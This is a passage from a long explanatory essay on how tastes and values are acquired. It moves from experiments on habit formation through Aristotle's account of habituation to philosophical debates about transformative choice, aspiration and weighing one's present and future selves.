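The result doesn't always repeat. Quartz, in *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, reported a trial with 836 new members of a gym. Some could earn a $30 or $60 gift card for nine visits in six weeks, while a control group got $30 whether they went or not. The groups rewarded for attendance went slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. These people had just chosen to join a gym, and nine visits in six weeks is less demanding than eight in four, so the payments may have had less to change. Both trials measured attendance, not enjoyment. A student who keeps going may have come to like exercise, or may just have learned where the lockers are and stopped feeling embarrassed, and the term "consumption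 capital" covers all of these changes.

### Handwashing in West Bengal

Direct tests of the prediction about foresight are rare, but *Rational Habit Formation* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022) reports one, an experiment on handwashing. According to the Global Handwashing Partnership, it covered 2,943 households in 105 villages in the Birbhum district of West Bengal. The researchers gave out soap dispensers with sensors that recorded the time of each use. They also monitored handwashing in some households and gave some households tickets for washing.

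The American Economic Association reports that households with tickets washed 62 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for those that had only the dispenser. They kept washing more for several months after the tickets stopped, then fell back to the other group's level. But the following winter they washed nearly twice as much as that group. So the habit had survived, but it seems to have become seasonal. This does not fit easily with the simplest version of the theory, in which the stock wears away at a steady rate.

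To test for foresight, Hussam and colleagues told some households in advance that monitoring would begin later. Those households washed their hands more even before it began, as the theory predicts for people who know that a habit will be worth having. But a family that has just heard it will be monitored may already feel watched, so this is good but not conclusive evidence of foresight. Either way, the parents had reason to want the habit, since children in households that received dispensers gained weight and height.

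### The brands people grew up with

The longest-lasting evidence concerns groceries. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) matched two years of barcode scans from 38,098 American households with a survey of where each shopper had lived. They compared purchases of the two best-selling brands in each of 238 categories, such as canned soup and cola. The leading brand's share differs a good deal between states, so they could study how moving between states affected what people bought.

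Suppose the leading cola takes 40 per cent of purchases in the state where a woman grew up and 80 per cent in the state she moves to. On their estimates, about 60 per cent of the gap closes at once because she now faces different shops, prices and advertisements, taking her share to 64 per cent. Closing half of the remaining gap, which brings her to 72 per cent, takes more than 20 years, and a difference is still detectable after 50. People who moved after the age of 25 also drifted towards their new neighbours' choices, so these preferences are not fixed in childhood.

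People who moved do not seem to have been unusual to begin with. Before the move they shopped much like others in their home state, and for brands that appeared only afterwards, where they used to live made no difference. Bronnenberg and colleagues describe the pattern with a stock of "brand capital" that loses about 2.6 per cent of its force each year. They assume that shoppers do not look ahead, unlike the planners in Becker and Murphy's theory, so the persistence of a habit is not itself evidence of rational planning. They also acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate habit from beliefs about quality, old advertisements or other people's example. The persistence was stronger for heavily advertised products and those consumed in view of others, but it was substantial for other products too.

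Explaining this evidence with consumption capital stretches the concept a long way. A listener with music capital hears things in a fugue that she used to miss. Shoppers often cannot pick out their favourite brand in a blind tasting, so thirty years of buying it has not taught them to taste more in it. Economists treat both as returns on past use, although only the listener has gained a skill.

### What a model with fixed tastes leaves out

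The theory of rational addiction assumes that people foresee how their habits will grow, and often they don't. The new gym members in the trial that Quartz reported expected to go three times a week on average, but they went twice in the first week and about once a week after two months. The economist Makris objects that the existing theory ignored the fact that consumers often don't fully know how addictive a good will be for them. Charness and Gneezy cite economists who explain bad habits by a lack of self-control, with people giving too much weight to the present and then regretting it.

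Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette propose a rival model in which people have tastes but don't know what they are. An opera-goer is pleasantly or unpleasantly surprised by each visit and revises her opinion of how much she likes opera. Experience can therefore put her off, whereas in Stigler and Becker's account listening always adds to her capital. The rival model better fits the artichoke purée result, since only some of the children came to like it. But it assumes that the taste already existed, which is different from the case of someone who hopes to acquire a value she cannot yet appreciate.

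The other objection concerns legitimacy. In Stigler and Becker's terms, nobody ever creates a taste, so nobody can create one wrongly. Daniel and Elsa have both built up jazz capital, and both get more from an hour of jazz than they used to. An economist can count the drugs and the lost evenings as costs to Elsa, but can't count her conversion as a wrong, because on this account her tastes haven't changed.

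Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising has the same gap. They argue, against Galbraith, that an advertisement does not change what people want. It makes them believe that each unit of the product gives them more of something they always wanted, such as prestige, and this acts like a price cut. They say the belief may be correct or incorrect. Honest and dishonest advertisements therefore have the same effect on demand in their model, and any objection to the dishonest ones has to rest on something outside it.

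Defenders reply that the theory is a tool for explaining behaviour and should be judged by its results. Anyone can say that tastes changed, but a theory of prices makes claims that can turn out to be false. It predicts, for example, that people respond to announced changes, and the households in West Bengal did. Becker and Murphy also answer the complaint that real addicts are miserable. They argue that people often turn to an addictive good because something such as a divorce has already made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still if someone stopped them. They compare smokers who say they want to quit and can't to single people who say they want to marry and can't. In their view, both will do it when they find a way that makes the long-term benefit worth the short-term hardship.

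This is a fair defence of fixed tastes as a working assumption. A theory of demand need not settle what parents may do to children. But Stigler and Becker also conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented him from using it. Accurate predictions of what he buys do not support that conclusion, because a model in which tastes change could make the same predictions. The conclusion depends on assuming that the drug left his standards for judging his life unchanged, which is the point in dispute.

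## Can people be trained to want what is good?

Aristotle thought that a good upbringing changes what a person enjoys and what upsets them, and so the standards by which they judge their life. Stigler and Becker hold these fixed. In Aristotle's account, the change comes through habituation, in which people acquire a character by repeatedly acting and feeling in a certain way. Philosophers still argue about how habituation could work.

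### Becoming just by acting justly

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people acquire intellectual virtues mostly through teaching, and moral virtues such as justice, courage and temperance through habit. He argues that nobody has moral virtue by nature, because habit cannot change what a thing does by nature. A stone thrown upward ten thousand times will still fall. But moral virtue is not contrary to human nature either, since people are naturally able to acquire it and do so through practice. They become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, whereas they do not get eyesight by looking at things.

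Practice can form bad habits as well as good ones, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad players. Someone who always runs from danger becomes a coward, and someone who rushes at every danger becomes rash. So learners need a teacher to correct them from early on. Aristotle thought the habits people form in youth make "all the difference".

Aristotle thought that what people enjoy shows whether they have acquired a virtue. If two men turn down a third glass of wine, one gladly and the other resentfully, he would call the first temperate and the second self-indulgent. The right education, he says, teaches people "both to delight in and to be pained by the things that we ought". The gym trials did not apply this test, because they counted only visits and did not measure whether people came to enjoy exercise.

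In Book 10 of the same work, Aristotle explains why argument cannot replace training. If arguments could make people good, he says, those who supply them would have earned very great rewards. Most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, and they have no idea what is noble (meaning fine or admirable) because they have never tasted it. Habit has to prepare them for argument first, as a farmer prepares the soil for seed. Aristotle wanted laws to provide much of this training, for adults as well as children, partly because people hate a person who thwarts them but do not find a good law burdensome. He also thought fathers had advantages, since their children already love them and tend to obey, and a father can suit the training to each child.

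### What music lessons are for

In *Politics*, Aristotle applies the same idea to music. He says that virtue consists in "rejoicing and loving and hating aright", and that music gives the young practice at it. In his view, rhythms and melodies imitate anger, gentleness and courage, and listeners come to feel the same things. People used to enjoying imitations of good character are therefore not far from enjoying the real thing. He thinks children should learn to play as well as listen, because people who have never performed are poor judges of performance. But he would have them stop well short of professional skill, once they can delight in noble melodies. He would have kept the flute out of lessons because he thought it too exciting, and he favoured the Dorian mode, a type of scale that he thought made people steady.

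Bruellmann calls Aristotle's theory of music's moral effects difficult to comprehend, and the evidence for it is thin. Aristotle appeals to common experience and to earlier writers who agreed with him. The Tsimane found consonant and dissonant chords equally pleasant, which makes it doubtful that any scale has the same effect on everyone, let alone a moral one. Aristotle's more modest claim, that lessons can teach people what to enjoy, fits the evidence on how tastes form.

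Aristotle's political reasons are more worrying. He says that education should mould citizens to suit their form of government, and that no citizen belongs to himself, because all belong to the state. Elsa's cult could say the same about its members. Aristotle would answer that a good city forms better people than a cult does. That may be true, but he would be defending the training only by its result.

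### The puzzle about beginners

Aristotle raises an objection to his own account:

1. People become just by doing just acts.
2. Anyone who does just acts is already just, as anyone who writes grammatically is already a grammarian.
3. So people would have to be just before they could become just.

He rejects the second step. A man may write a correct sentence by luck or because someone told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge. Russell (2023) takes this to be an ordinary point about skills, which people learn by first doing as beginners what they will later do expertly.

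Aristotle then adds that virtue demands more than a craft does. A wall is a good wall whatever the builder was thinking, but a person acts justly only if she meets three conditions:

- She knows what she is doing.
- She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
- She acts from a firm and settled character.

Aristotle says that a craft requires only knowledge. For virtue, he says, knowledge counts for little, while choosing virtuous acts for their own sake and acting from a firm character count for everything. People come to meet these two conditions by doing just acts often.

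Most scholars take the objection to be about how a beginner can get started, but Margaret Hampson argues in *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* (2021) that the imagined opponent thinks virtue is nothing more than doing virtuous acts. On that view, a child who had shared once would have nothing left to acquire, so Aristotle would need to show why the child should keep practising. His three conditions show this, because one act of sharing cannot give the child a settled character.

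On either reading, repetition does not obviously explain how someone comes to do a thing for a different reason, though it easily explains why she keeps doing it.

### One child, four explanations

Suppose Ruth is six and her father makes her share her sweets with her younger brother, though she would rather keep them. At twenty, she shares gladly because it is fair.

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains the change by pleasure. Ruth's father tells her that sharing is fair, and at first she takes his word for it. He then guides her through many cases, and by sharing she discovers that she enjoys it because it is fair. Burnyeat argues that people have not really learned that an act is good in itself until they love it for that. Ruth now has what Aristotle calls "the that", meaning she knows for herself which acts are fair. She learns why they are fair, which he calls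 "the because", only later, from reflection or from lectures like Aristotle's. Adults can set out to acquire a value in a similar way, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, but Ruth's father started the process for her.

Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, rejects Burnyeat's account. He thinks beginners mostly do not enjoy good acts. Ruth wants the sweets, and a frightened soldier takes no pleasure in standing his ground. Even good people often dislike doing the right thing, such as punishing their own child or listening politely to a bore. Burnyeat's account is also circular. If Ruth enjoys sharing because she chooses it for its fairness, she must already care about fairness, so the enjoyment cannot be what taught her to care. Practice makes games more fun because skill is most of what makes a game enjoyable, but a person can become very efficient at sharing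 and still hate it.

On Curzer's own account, pain does most of the work:

1. Ruth shares because her father will punish her if she doesn't.
2. She starts to feel ashamed of keeping everything, even when nobody would punish her. She now wants to be fair, but she is a poor judge of what fairness requires.
3. People point out when she has been unfair, and the shame teaches her. She now knows what is fair but often fails to do it.
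4. She regrets these failures, and to avoid the regret she begins to share reliably, though grudgingly.
5. She comes to regret the grudging as well, and it fades.
6. Someone explains why fairness matters, and she is ready to understand.

Aristotle calls punishment a kind of cure and says that the majority obey fear. But Curzer admits that his series of stages is somewhat speculative, and it depends heavily on the move from fear to shame. Instead of coming to feel shame, Ruth might just become good at not getting caught.

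Marta Jimenez thinks that repetition alone could not take anyone from fear or appetite to a love of fairness. In *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016), she argues that learners must already act for the sake of the noble before they have a virtuous character. She adds in *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good* (2020) that shame makes this possible. Suppose Ruth's father catches her with her brother's share. She is upset by more than the scolding, because she wants to deserve her father's good opinion as well as to have it. This gives her a first, partial grasp of fairness that practice can strengthen.

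Reviewers have questioned Jimenez's account of where this grasp comes from. A review of *Aristotle on shame and learning to be good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, for Aristotle, nature supplies only the capacity for virtue and no head start towards it. It also suggests that music might produce the love of noble action without shame. A 2021 review of the book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review defends familiarity. A child whose parents force her to take piano lessons may come to enjoy playing for itself, and a child might come to enjoy sharing in the same way. The evidence on mere exposure gives this only limited support, because contact alone rarely turns a dislike into a liking. But a piano pupil also gains skill, and Ruth may gain something comparable, such as a brother who shares back.

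Hampson, in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, doubts that learners need good motives at the start. She argues that people can discover something about a virtuous act by doing it, and that this discovery can change their motives. Someone who only watches others act is in a different position. Ruth, for example, might share to win praise and, by doing so, find out what sharing is like.

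These scholars disagree about what Aristotle meant, and no experiment will settle that. But each of their four accounts could be true of some children. The experiment with felt-tip pens gives some reason to worry about Curzer's route, since a child who shares to avoid punishment may conclude that the point of sharing is to avoid punishment. However, stickers did no harm when children disliked the vegetable to begin with, and Ruth dislikes sharing, so the worry may not apply to her.

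The readings also differ in how well they protect a child from bad teaching. If Ruth has to find out for herself that sharing is good, she might find that something else her father praises is not. Shame offers less protection. Adults have made children ashamed of being left-handed, and that shame felt as real as any other, though there was nothing to be ashamed of. Jimenez replies that learners choose whose opinions to care about and should care about those of decent people, but a six-year-old has hardly made that choice.

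### Is habituation only conditioning?

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, gave the problem its modern form in *Reason and Habit* (1963). Educators want to produce people who think for themselves and act intelligently, but children are easiest to shape before they can reason about how to live, so adults have to train their habits instead. The problem is how habit can produce a person who reasons. Peters answered that children have to pass through habit and tradition to reach reason, and that adults must instil habits in ways that do not stunt children's later reasoning.

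A harsher critic would say that habituation is only conditioning, like teaching a dog to salivate at a bell. Smith (1988) explains that the process might seem to involve no thinking because Aristotle says habit works on an irrational part of the soul. Burnyeat replies that upbringing gives people knowledge of which acts are noble or just, as well as tendencies to perform them. Hampson's *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* argues that it is misleading to call habituation non-rational, because it can include many kinds of activity. Even Curzer agrees that acting fairly out of habit cannot mean doing the same thing every time. Ruth normally splits things equally, for example, but she should let her brother have the whole blanket when he is ill.

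In *Aristotelian Habits*, Makin (2013) argues that practice may start under someone else's direction, but at some point the learner has to make her own decisions. A sullen parent who changes nappies exactly as instructed will not become a good parent by doing so, and nobody learns chess by moving the pieces to impress a teacher.

This leads Makin to a new puzzle. Nobody can choose an action as a way of succeeding while knowing that it will fail. A general who knows that an advance will lose the battle cannot order it as his way of winning. But a new parent who knows she is a novice seems to know that she will not yet parent well, so it is hard to see how she can make the decisions she needs to make in order to practise. Makin's solution is that novices mostly don't realise they are novices. If he is right, people learn to be good partly by overestimating how good they already are.

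So Aristotle's defenders can answer the charge of conditioning as long as the training ends in understanding. But that understanding could amount to very little, because on Burnyeat's reading, learning "the because" means learning what explains and justifies the beliefs one already has. A boy from a Spartan family might learn excellent reasons for living like a Spartan. Aristotle also thought that people with bad habits cannot follow a good argument, so the well-trained can easily dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as badly trained.

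Aristotle praised the Spartans for taking education seriously, but he thought their drill brutalised children and did not work. Sparta had beaten other cities only while nobody else trained, he said, and now lost to them in war and athletics. A Spartan who could make that criticism and act on it would have understood his upbringing rather than just absorbed it.

### What happens when schools try

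Modern character education programmes try to teach children virtues such as honesty, kindness and self-control. A study from the 1920s raised doubts about whether children have such virtues as general traits. The American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of being caught. The average correlation between two different tests of honesty was only about 0.23, so a child who cheated in an exam might well be honest at a party game. A defender of Aristotle could reply that he did not expect children to have a firm character yet.

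In 2010 the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reported a randomised trial of seven programmes in 84 primary schools. On average the programmes did not improve pupils' social skills, behaviour, academic results or views of their school. Some of the comparison schools were running similar activities, which would have hidden part of any benefit.

Meta-analyses have found more encouraging results. *The Impact of Enhancing Students' Social and Emotional Learning* (Durlak et al., 2011) pooled 213 programmes with about 270,000 pupils. The programmes teach children to manage their feelings and get on with others, which overlaps with character education but is not the same. Social and emotional skills improved by 0.57 standard deviations and helpful behaviour by 0.24, while conduct problems fell by 0.22. Only about 15 per cent of the studies followed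 pupils for six months or more, and the gains in skills and behaviour were smaller by then. *The State of Evidence for Social and Emotional Learning* (Cipriano et al., 2023) covered 424 studies from 53 countries and also found improvements in skills and behaviour.

The meta-analyses include many small studies, some by people who designed the programme, and such studies tend to report larger effects. Teachers who know that their class is taking part may also rate its behaviour generously. It seems that schools can improve behaviour a little, for a while, and that ready-made programmes often add nothing to what a school already does.

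Even a large effect would not settle Aristotle's question. A teacher who reports that Ruth shares more has seen her act justly. To know whether Ruth has changed, someone would have to find out whether she shares when nobody is looking, whether she likes sharing, and what she thinks it is for.

### Giving and criticising reasons

The replies to Peters suggest testing whether training is legitimate by asking if the learner can eventually give the reasons for what she has learned to want, and criticise them. At twenty, Ruth might say that her brother's enjoyment counts as much as hers. She might also decide that her father's rule was too crude, because an equal split isn't always fair. If she can do both, her father's training left her able to judge that training.

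Being able to give reasons for a preference is a weak test of whether it was formed legitimately, because cults drill their members in reasons too. Elsa could probably defend jazz at length. A better test is whether she has heard a good case against the cult's view and could come to accept it without losing all her friends.

The test can be unfair, because many kind people cannot explain why kindness matters, and that does not mean their parents brainwashed them. It is fairer to ask whether they notice when a rule they learned gives a cruel result. The test also suits values better than tastes. Daniel can point out what he hears in a solo, but he does not need an argument to justify enjoying it.

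It also comes too late to guide a parent directly. Nobody can ask Ruth the question when she is six, and she could not have agreed to the training. Her father can only make a good answer more likely later. He can tell her why she has to share, let her argue back, and admit it when she finds a case where his rule is unfair.

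## Can it be rational to seek a taste or value one does not yet have?

Ruth's father decided for her that she should learn to share. Adults often make this kind of decision for themselves, as Daniel did when he spent weeks listening to jazz that had sent him to sleep. It is hard to explain why that was sensible, because on most accounts of rational choice people should do whatever best serves what they already care about, and Daniel did not yet care about jazz. An economist would reply that he was building up music capital, but Daniel could not have known how much it would add to his enjoyment.

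### Decisions that change the person who makes them

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Decision theory has nothing to say to someone picking one of several identical sweets, because she has no reason to prefer any of them. It also struggles with very big personal decisions, such as Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne. Ullmann-Margalit calls such a decision "opting" when it has four features:

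- It is likely to transform the person's beliefs and values.
- She cannot undo it, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows this, and believes she has a real choice.
- The option she rejects stays in her mind, and she may judge her life by comparison with it.

*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) describes a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He was pleased to have preferences that he had earlier not wanted. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he chose rightly, and who can judge.

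L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raised another difficulty in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but they say you have to become one to understand why. Their recommendation is weak evidence, since the bite may have changed what they want.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes both what a person knows and what she prefers, in ways she cannot foresee. Some experiences do only the first. In an example that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes from Paul, people can tell you that durian fruit smells of dead rats, but you won't know what it tastes like until you try it. Having a child usually does both. Paul's argument against the standard theory goes roughly like this:

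1. To choose rationally, a person has to put a value on each possible outcome.
2. If she cares about what her life will be like, an outcome's value depends on what it would be like to live it.
3. She can't know that about a new kind of experience until she has had it, so she has no value to enter.
4. The experience may also change what she cares about. Even if she had the right figure, she would not know whether to judge by her present standards or her later ones.

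The woman deciding whether to go to a jazz concert could give a lively evening a value of 10 because she had enjoyed lively evenings before. Someone who has never had a child cannot value parenthood this way. Other parents can describe their own experience, but they can't tell her what hers will be like.

Paul's argument applies only when a decision depends on what an experience will be like. Someone who emigrates to escape a war doesn't need to know how living abroad will feel. *Rational transformative decision-making* (Villiger 2023) discusses the reply that people can often rank their options without knowing what each would be like. A person can rank heroin addiction below her present life without having tried it. Most new tastes are also easy to drop, and Paul accepts that people can try a new food or book and move on if they dislike it. Her argument is more troubling for a girl deciding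 whether to give up a normal childhood to train as a figure skater.

Paul proposes that we choose for the sake of discovery. A woman can't know whether she would enjoy being a parent, but she can know whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. If she would rather keep the life and preferences she has, she can rationally choose that instead. Paul writes in her book that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation" (quoted in Rushton, *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*).

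Wanting to discover what something is like is a good reason to try it, but it does not help much in choosing what to try, since heroin and cults also reveal something new. It also doesn't quite explain why Daniel carried on with jazz after finding his first concert dull. If he wanted to discover what it is like to love jazz, he must already have suspected that loving it was worth something.

### The music student

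Agnes Callard thinks it is a mistake to look for a single moment of choice, because people usually approach a new value gradually. Before they decide to have children, for instance, they look after other people's and imagine having their own. She calls this process aspiration, a person's own work toward a value they do not yet fully hold.

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls this student Jane and contrasts her with another student, Brad. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get it without understanding music at all. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate it yet, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens a bit longer. She also can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get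 out of the class.

Callard argues that the usual explanations of why Jane listens don't work. If Jane listened only for the grade, she would be no different from Brad. If she said she listened because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't have. Combining the two reasons doesn't help, because they would describe a music lover who is, strangely, taking an appreciation class.

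In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) concludes that Jane has a single reason to learn to value music. It combines what appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate, with the value she will see in music if she succeeds. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, one that rests on a partial grasp of a value the person hopes to grasp fully later. She argues that such reasons are a problem for internalists, who think that people's reasons must follow from what they already want, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

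People can also change themselves to serve values they already hold, which Callard calls self-cultivation, a narrower term than cultivation. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts two changes in her own life. She gave up being a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, because she already valued hospitality and thought a good guest should enjoy what her hosts cooked. But when she went to Berkeley to study classics, she wasn't doing it to serve a value she already held. She could see something good in a classicist's life, but the only reason she could have given was a vague wish to be fulfilled.

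This raises a puzzle that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Jane's new value follows from her old ones, she isn't creating anything new. But if it has no connection with them, its arrival is not her own doing. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, answers that the new value guides Jane's efforts to acquire it, rather than following from her old ones. She tries to live up to the person she hopes to become and judges her present efforts by that person's standards. Her present desires can still cause everything she does, even though her later self sets the standard for whether she is doing it well. Parents and teachers can help, but they usually can't change what someone values unless she takes part.

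### Does Jane need a special kind of reason?

Katsafanas doubts that seeking a new value requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. He deliberately kept at it until he loved running for its own sake. At first the side benefits were just enough to keep him going. Then running got easier, and he noticed new things to enjoy, such as control over his own tiredness. He had ordinary reasons throughout, though they changed as he went along.

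He also points out that people often have reasons they can't simply add together. A good athlete wants to win, but not against children, and he wants a challenge, but not one he could get by stuffing rocks in his socks. We don't need a new theory of reasons to explain why he looks for a strong opponent he can beat. It is also normal to understand one's goals only in part. Jane can say that people she respects value music and that she is trying to understand why, which is a good reason.

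Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard's example describes the wrong kind of student. If a music student, Jane, partly grasps the value of music, she has already had some contact with it. Perhaps a piece once moved her, or she saw friends absorbed in a concert and wondered what they were hearing. She takes the class because music interests her, and when her enthusiasm fades she can remind herself of what drew her in. Callard's student, by contrast, seems to take almost no pleasure in music. Wolfson suspects that she acts out of guilt at not appreciating music as she thinks she should, and that she cares no more about music itself than about snail-racing.

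Callard has an answer to each of these explanations:

- **Curiosity.** She says that in studying classics she was not experimenting, as one might with a new flavour of ice cream, but setting herself the task of liking it. A curious person who gets bored has learned what she wanted to know and can stop. Jane thinks her boredom is a flaw in her appreciation, and tries again.
- **Trust in others.** Trusting people who love music may lead Jane to believe it is valuable, but valuing something also involves feeling and motivation. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but doesn't value it enough to travel to Germany to hear it, as someone like her mother might.
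- **A partial desire.** A weak desire for music explains why Jane would listen to some. It doesn't explain why she would try to make the desire stronger.

The reply about desire is the weakest, since Katsafanas had several other desires that gave him reason to learn to love running. The reply about boredom seems right, because Jane holds herself to the standard of a better listener than she is, and curiosity alone would not make her do that. But she may have got that standard from her teacher, so it does not prove that she has a new kind of reason. The dispute is mostly about how to describe Jane, since even the critics accept that somebody with a little interest in music can sensibly work to increase it.

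A greater worry is that Jane's attitude would be useful to a bad teacher. If she always blames her boredom on herself, she will never conclude that the music is bad. Dracula's friends also say you can't understand until you have joined, and Elsa's cult could say the same. Callard has a partial defence, because she thinks people can aspire only to something good. She says a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, since being a gangster has no value for him to learn to see.

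Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, thinks this moralises values too much. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, and he was not obviously wrong to think that worth working for. If Callard is right about the gangster, her account judges the result of a change as well as the process. Thomason adds that someone learning to like yoga may be unable to tell whether she is starting to enjoy it or just telling herself so, especially if she feels she ought to like it. Jane is safer if she can, like Wolfson's student, decide that music isn't for her and leave.

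### Weighing present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew keeps decision theory but changes whose values count. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2017) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a £6,000 trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If only his present tastes counted, he should take the offer, but doing so seems silly.

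In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the website Open for Debate, Pettigrew compares a person to a group made up of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the whole group, so Pettigrew argues that it should rate each option by a weighted average of the ratings that the selves who live with that option would give it.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to learn to love classical music. She currently rates learning at 2 and not learning at 5. If she learns, she will come to rate it at 9. If she doesn't, her tastes will stay the same and she will go on rating that choice at 5. Let w be the weight she gives her future self, so that her present self gets 1 − w. The two options are then worth:

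Learning: 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

Not learning: 5(1 − w) + 5w = 5

Learning is better if w is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At a weight of 40 per cent, learning is worth 4.8, which is less than the 5 she gets without it, so she should not learn. At 45 per cent it is worth 5.15, so she should.

Pettigrew doesn't give an exact weight. He argues that she must give her future selves some weight, because her decision affects them, though she may be entitled to favour her present self a bit. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. Suppose she saved up for a violin at fifteen, and her fifteen-year-old self would rate learning at 8 and not learning at 3. She might give that self a weight of 20 per cent, her present self 50 and her future self 30. Learning is then worth 5.3 and not learning 4.6, so learning is the better choice even though her future self's weight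 is below 3/7. On Pettigrew's account, two people with identical ratings could therefore rationally make opposite choices.

Under the simple rule of weighting each self by how long it lasts, the present wishes of somebody with forty years ahead of her would hardly count. If she gave all the weight to her present self, she would never learn anything she didn't already want to learn. Any weighting in between depends on a judgment about what she owes her other selves, which the formula doesn't provide.

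The ratings are also a problem, because the woman has to put two selves on the same scale. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, which people can measure equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The choice of scale makes no difference for one person at one time, but it matters when she compares selves. If her future self's 9 is worth only 4.5 on her present scale, learning can't be worth more than 4.5 however she weights the two selves, so it can't beat 5. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether people can compare selves in this way.

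Paul would also ask how she knows that the figure will be 9. She could treat this as an ordinary uncertainty and estimate it from other people's experience. If she has an even chance of coming to love music, and will otherwise still rate it at 2, learning is worth 2 + 3.5w, so it is the better choice only if her future self gets a weight above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Paul objects that a person who relies on statistics about others is not really making the choice her own. That objection is stronger for having a child than for learning music, because a few lessons would give the woman some evidence about herself.

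### A pleasant brainwashing

Suppose a cult offers the same woman two weeks in the country that are certain to leave her loving classical music. The treatment is painless, and she will never find out how it worked. She rates going at 2 and staying at home at 5, and afterwards she will rate having gone at 9. These are the same figures as for learning, so the brainwashing passes if the weight given to her future self is above 3/7. It does better than real lessons, because lessons often fail.

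| Option | Value to the group of selves | Weight the future self needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons certain to work | 2 + 7w | 43% |
| Lessons with an even chance of working | 2 + 3.5w | 86% |
| Brainwashing that ends in a rating of 9 | 2 + 7w | 43% |
| Brainwashing that ends in a rating of 100 | 2 + 98w | 3% |

The last row shows that more thorough brainwashing needs less weight to pass. Capping the ratings would prevent that, but a cult that reached the cap would still score at least as high as any teacher.

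Pettigrew could reply that only the woman's present self may decide for the group, so the cult has no right to do the sum on her behalf. That is a good reason not to kidnap her, but she might still do the sum herself and find that it favours accepting the invitation. He could also say that most people would hate to acquire a taste this way. She can include this meta-preference, a preference about how her preferences may change, in her present rating. If she rates the fortnight at −50 instead of 2, her future self needs a weight of about 93 per cent for the sum to favour accepting. This protects people who strongly object to brainwashing, but not someone who is too tired or lonely to mind.

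The remaining option is to give no weight to selves that brainwashing creates. That gives the right answer, but only because we have already judged brainwashing illegitimate by some other test. Pettigrew sees a similar difficulty with nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. A nudge can create the approval that seems to justify it, as Mary's default health plan did. The sum can help a person decide whether a taste is worth acquiring, but only once she knows that the way of acquiring it is acceptable.

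### Drifting

The woman making this calculation knows that she is making a decision. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with two other ways people's lives change, converting and drifting. A person who converts knows that her life is about to change but feels she has no choice, and she usually comes to condemn her earlier life. A person who drifts makes choices without realising how much they will change her. Each step seems ordinary, and she notices only later that she wants different things.

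Finley's feed served up one jazz video after another, and Finley drifted into an obsession with jazz. It was reasonable to watch each video, but Finley never had a reason to ask whether becoming obsessed with jazz was a good idea. Drifting can also be harmless. Thomason describes someone who starts exercising early because it is her only free time, and later finds that she has become a morning person. She never set out to become one, but she can explain well what is good about it. Thomason asks whether deliberate aspiration might be the exception, and suspects that philosophers, who tend to be reflective about their own lives, overestimate how common it is.

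No one planned for the early riser to become a morning person, whereas a company chose what Finley saw next. Small steps are also useful to someone who takes them deliberately. A woman who signs up for violin lessons one term at a time learns more each term about what playing is like for her, which is the information Paul says she lacks at the start. She can then decide whether to pay for another term.

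## Is a trained taste a better taste?

The woman taking violin lessons may wonder whether the taste she is acquiring is better than her old one or only different. Teachers of music and literature usually assume it is better. The philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill tried to justify that assumption by appealing to what experienced people enjoy, and later researchers have tested how far such people's judgment can be trusted.

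### Hume's true judges

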